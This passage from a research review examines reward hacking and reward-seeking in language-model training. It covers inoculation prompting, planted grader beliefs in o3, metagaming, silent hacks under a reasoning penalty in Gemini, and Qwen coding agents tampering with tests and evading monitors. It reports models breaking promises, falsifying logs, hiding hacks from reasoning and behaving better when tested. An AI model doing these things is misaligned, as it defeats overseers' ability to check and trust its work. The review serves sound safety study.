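*Conditional misalignment* reports the same pattern in several data sets. Harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could set off misbehaviour, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the models trained on their own answers or on answers with written reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt's effect depended less on its wording than on how closely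 the model's internal state resembled its state during inoculated training. That study covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and established only a correlation.

Moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training does not remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that uses an invented word to mark text as quarantined. On one set of questions, the inoculated model's misalignment score was 0.21 with the usual prompt and 0.51 with a prompt containing a quarantine cue. Prompts that mentioned a sandbox or a simulation also raised the score. Developers who use inoculation therefore have to test the finished model with prompts that resemble the training prompt as well as with ordinary ones.

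### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
| Ways to cheat | Three, usable on every task | Many, few of them universal | Two, described with examples |
| Told about them | Yes, in prompts or documents | No | Yes, in the prompt |
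| Wider misbehaviour | Inconsistent | Essentially none | Clear rise, smaller without one test |

The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Two of the experiments used GPT-OSS 120B, and hacking caused little or no misalignment in either. EleutherAI's tests had already shown that model families differ in how readily they generalize hacking itself. But GPT-OSS and Kimi both developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. If the choice of model is responsible, these models must respond differently to hacks they find themselves. One commenter suggested that Claude's character is more consistent across contexts, so bad behaviour in one spreads more easily to others. Nobody has tested this on the models used in these experiments.

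Telling a model about the hacks could also affect whether it misbehaves more widely. A document or prompt that calls several tricks "reward hacking" may lead the model to associate them with what it has read about misaligned AI, whereas a model that discovers the tricks itself may learn them only as techniques. The three results fit this idea, as does the increase in misalignment that the documents caused before any hacking. Documents are not essential, however, since misalignment also appeared in runs that used only prompts.

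The Qwen model trained by Beigi and colleagues received neither, and its misaligned answers to non-coding questions still increased during training. Differences in how well versions of the model could reason about exploits accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in their misalignment. Both rose over time, so the correlation could be a side effect of training in general. The researchers note that the reasoning improved about 45 steps before misalignment rose, but many other things also change early in training. Training a copy of the model with the loopholes closed would be a better test.

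The teams make opposite predictions about the effect of task variety. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models only memorized three tricks, and that a wider range of tasks would have forced them to learn something more general and more dangerous. One reader deleted the written reasoning from 20 samples of a trained model, and the model still hacked in all 20, which supports the memorization explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that variety might instead make misalignment less likely, because a model that repeats one or two tricks might come to see itself as a cheat, while a model with many tricks might learn each as a separate skill.

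The second idea fits the three results better, since the rise was clearest in the experiment with two tricks and absent in the most varied one. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that they thought of it after seeing their results, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's. None of the teams changed the variety of tasks while keeping the model and everything else the same.

The evidence about the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, is more direct. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 32B learned to hack with or without the penalty, but with it, the model's written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because the model can produce the hack without reasoning about it. The reasoning would then have no effect on the reward, and the penalty would pull it back towards what the original model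 would have written.

*Preliminary investigation* (2026), a follow-up from UK AISI, repeated the comparison with three runs of each kind and found the same pattern. Models whose reasoning openly described the hack were about three times as misaligned as those whose reasoning did not. This was also true of a model trained with the penalty plus a small deduction for misleading reasoning, which suggests that open reasoning matters more than the penalty. Thinking "I am going to cheat" may connect the hack to the model's wider character in a way that a memorized trick does not. Alternatively, misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that has stopped writing down its intentions.

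The penalty cannot account for Yudelson and Ivanov's result. They did not use one, and GPT-OSS announced its cheating openly without becoming misaligned.

Differences between the evaluations explain some of the gap in results. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original judging instructions counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned, and replaced those instructions with a stricter standard. Yudelson and Ivanov ran many of the same tests and got scores near zero, so the choice of tests alone does not explain their result.

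A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. In a small check on one misaligned Olmo model, telling it that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. Every response in which the model wrote about being tested was judged aligned. The differences were small, and the researchers are not confident in them.

A simpler reason tests can miss misalignment is that they look nothing like the training tasks. *Conditional misalignment* describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the figure was 25 per cent. A commenter asked Yudelson and Ivanov whether they had looked for misalignment in coding-like contexts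 or with their training prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov have published their trained models, so other researchers could check coding-like contexts without repeating the training.

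## Evidence from large training runs

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiments on open models, but most of those experiments trained for no more than a few hundred steps. Leading models go through far more reinforcement learning, and only their developers and a few partners can examine the versions saved during training. Reports on these runs are hard to check and usually cover one run each, but they are the best evidence of how training at that scale affects the way a model treats its grader.

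### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do the task, as long as the grader rewards doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They consider a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour follows those beliefs.

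They mostly used choices with no right answer. A Python program can build a list with a loop, for example, or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which OpenAI's automated grader favours comprehensions and users prefer loops. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ is the share of solutions with comprehensions when the grader favours them, and $R_2$ the share when users do, the gap is

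$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model followed the grader more than the users.

The documents have to set two parties against each other because models otherwise assume that the parties agree. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model may then recognize that it is being tested. One model that recognized a test chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

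Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training one version of GPT-OSS 120B to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training to please users was too weak to overcome this. Changes between versions of a model are therefore more informative than the size of a single gap.

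### Early and late versions of o3

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from one reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law in every possible pair. They tested each pair with three coding habits and in two directions, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version.

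The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding evaluations grew between the early and late versions, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later versions had just learned more from the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

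| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

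### What the method can show about motives

These results show that the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, which is stronger evidence than finding the word "grader" in its reasoning. But they do not explain the effect. Reward might be the model's final goal, or a good score might be a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their method cannot distinguish them.

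The trend comes from one run of one model, on mostly short tasks. The same method showed no rise in Olmo 3, but a null result is hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable measurements, and even then models often failed to recall the planted preferences during a task. The o3 run also doesn't show which part of training caused the rise, so it doesn't test Apollo Research's prediction about varied tasks.

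The early and late versions of o3 differed little on a more direct test. On tasks that exposed clues about the grader, both took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of attempts. The measured growth in reward-seeking therefore depends on the test used.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning until they edited unit-test files. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the hacking version of GPT-OSS 120B shifted 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the researchers infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

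Yudelson and Ivanov, who studied hacking in the same two base models, concluded that training had taught the models a set of tricks. Both findings can be right if the models seek reward but are poor at finding new exploits. Højmark and colleagues had no baseline models trained with the loopholes closed, so it is also unclear how much of the increase came from hacking.

### Reasoning about grading during training

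OpenAI examined the same o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), this time by counting what the model wrote in its reasoning. Metagaming here means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

Metagaming became more common during training on both alignment and capability evaluations. A narrower kind, in which the model suspects that its alignment is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment evaluations, although the run included no alignment training. It stayed at zero on capability evaluations. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. On a task about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often as training went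 on.

The model's behavior did not change along with its reasoning about oversight. In one scenario, the model answers a survey about its ambitions and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it can falsify. Over the run, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and ended at about the same level. OpenAI also observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments during this period, and found no misaligned answers on two of the tests from Anthropic's study of emergent misalignment.

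Together with Højmark and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can become more reward-seeking without being rewarded for many hacks. A model that works out what hidden tests are likely to check can write better code, and an accurate checker will reward it for that. Under the odds rule, this habit grows because it raises the pass rate of honest work. Closing every loophole would remove the hacks but not this advantage. This explanation is an inference, and it assumes that OpenAI noticed most of the hacks that occurred.

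After this run, o3 went through further training, including alignment training. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Metagaming at the end of the capabilities run | In the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately scoring low on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Falsification on the first task also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

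### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

An accident at Google shows that training can produce the second outcome. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

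During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

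Selection can act only on differences that affect the reward. Suppose two attempts contain the same hack, but only one describes it in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning can penalize that attempt and miss the other, so undescribed hacks earn more reward and training makes them more common. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the model varies in how much it writes about what it is doing.

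The odds rule can describe this change within the hacks alone. The odds that a hack was silent rose from 0.13 to 0.57, a factor of about 4.5. If the total number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, as suspicious features in the solutions did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough, because suspicious features are not the same as hacks, but it suggests that the penalty did much more to encourage silence than to discourage hacking.

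The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how strongly it affects leading models. If training penalizes a model for discussing shortcuts, a drop in openly discussed shortcuts is not good evidence that the model takes fewer of them.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of a finished model's habits. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT. The team did not expect this result and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It does not conflict with the o3 findings, which concern changes within a reinforcement-learning run, but it is a reason to examine the fine-tuning data as well, as are the cheats in Countdown-Code.

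### How often coding agents game their tests

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed counts from a developer's own training. Alibaba's Qwen team trained an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, to fix problems in real software projects, using tests to determine the reward. The team had already hardened the environments by removing later changes from each project's history, since these could contain the fix, and by switching off network access for tasks that did not need it.

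An automated review then looked for suspicious behaviour in the model's attempts at the training tasks. Overall, 59.99 per cent of attempts passed. The last column below, calculated from the other two and the overall pass rate, is the pass rate of attempts with the behaviour divided by the pass rate of attempts without it, so it corresponds roughly to $a/b$ in the odds rule.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Ratio |
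|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 0.93 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 0.78 |
| Tampering with the code that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | 0.67 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 0.81 |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | 0.93 |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 1.22 |
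| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | 1.03 |

The first five behaviours exploit weaknesses in the environment, and none of them was positively associated with passing. If these ratios also held within each task, selection would make all five less common. This is the main argument for hardening, which does not have to prevent every attempt at gaming as long as gaming no longer passes more often than honest work. Retrieving a solution was still positively associated with passing, with a ratio of 1.22. If that ratio stayed constant, retrieval would grow from 4.32 per cent of attempts to half of them in about 16 rounds of filtering and perfect imitation.

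However, the ratios pool all the tasks, and a model may game tests mainly on the hard ones. Suppose it tampers only on tasks where honest attempts pass 10 per cent of the time and tampering passes 40 per cent of the time. If the overall pass rate is 60 per cent, tampering would appear to reduce the chance of passing, even though it quadruples that chance on those tasks. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering. Pass rates for each task, with and without gaming, would show whether gaming helps on the tasks where the model does it.

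Badly made tasks add to this danger. The Qwen team found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Honest attempts at such tasks rarely pass, so even an unreliable trick can pass more often. Removing low-quality tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

### Training with and without a monitor

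The team also trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network access and edited files, and penalized suspicious searches for the solution. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
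| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose the model trained without the monitor. As that model trained, a growing share of its passes relied on shortcuts, and its rate of clean passes dropped sharply towards the end. About 76 per cent of its flagged attempts passed, compared with about 65 per cent of the others, so the remaining shortcuts still gave an advantage after the environments were hardened.

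The Qwen team used the same monitor for both the penalty and the measurements, so any trick it missed counts as a clean pass. Selection would favour such tricks, as it favoured silent hacks in Google's run. The monitor checks what the model did, so a model cannot escape it just by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, but it could still find a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize. For this reason, the team reviewed new attempts after each stretch of training and added recurring tricks to the list.

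The team met a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write longer and longer code. When the judge instead used the finished page by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.
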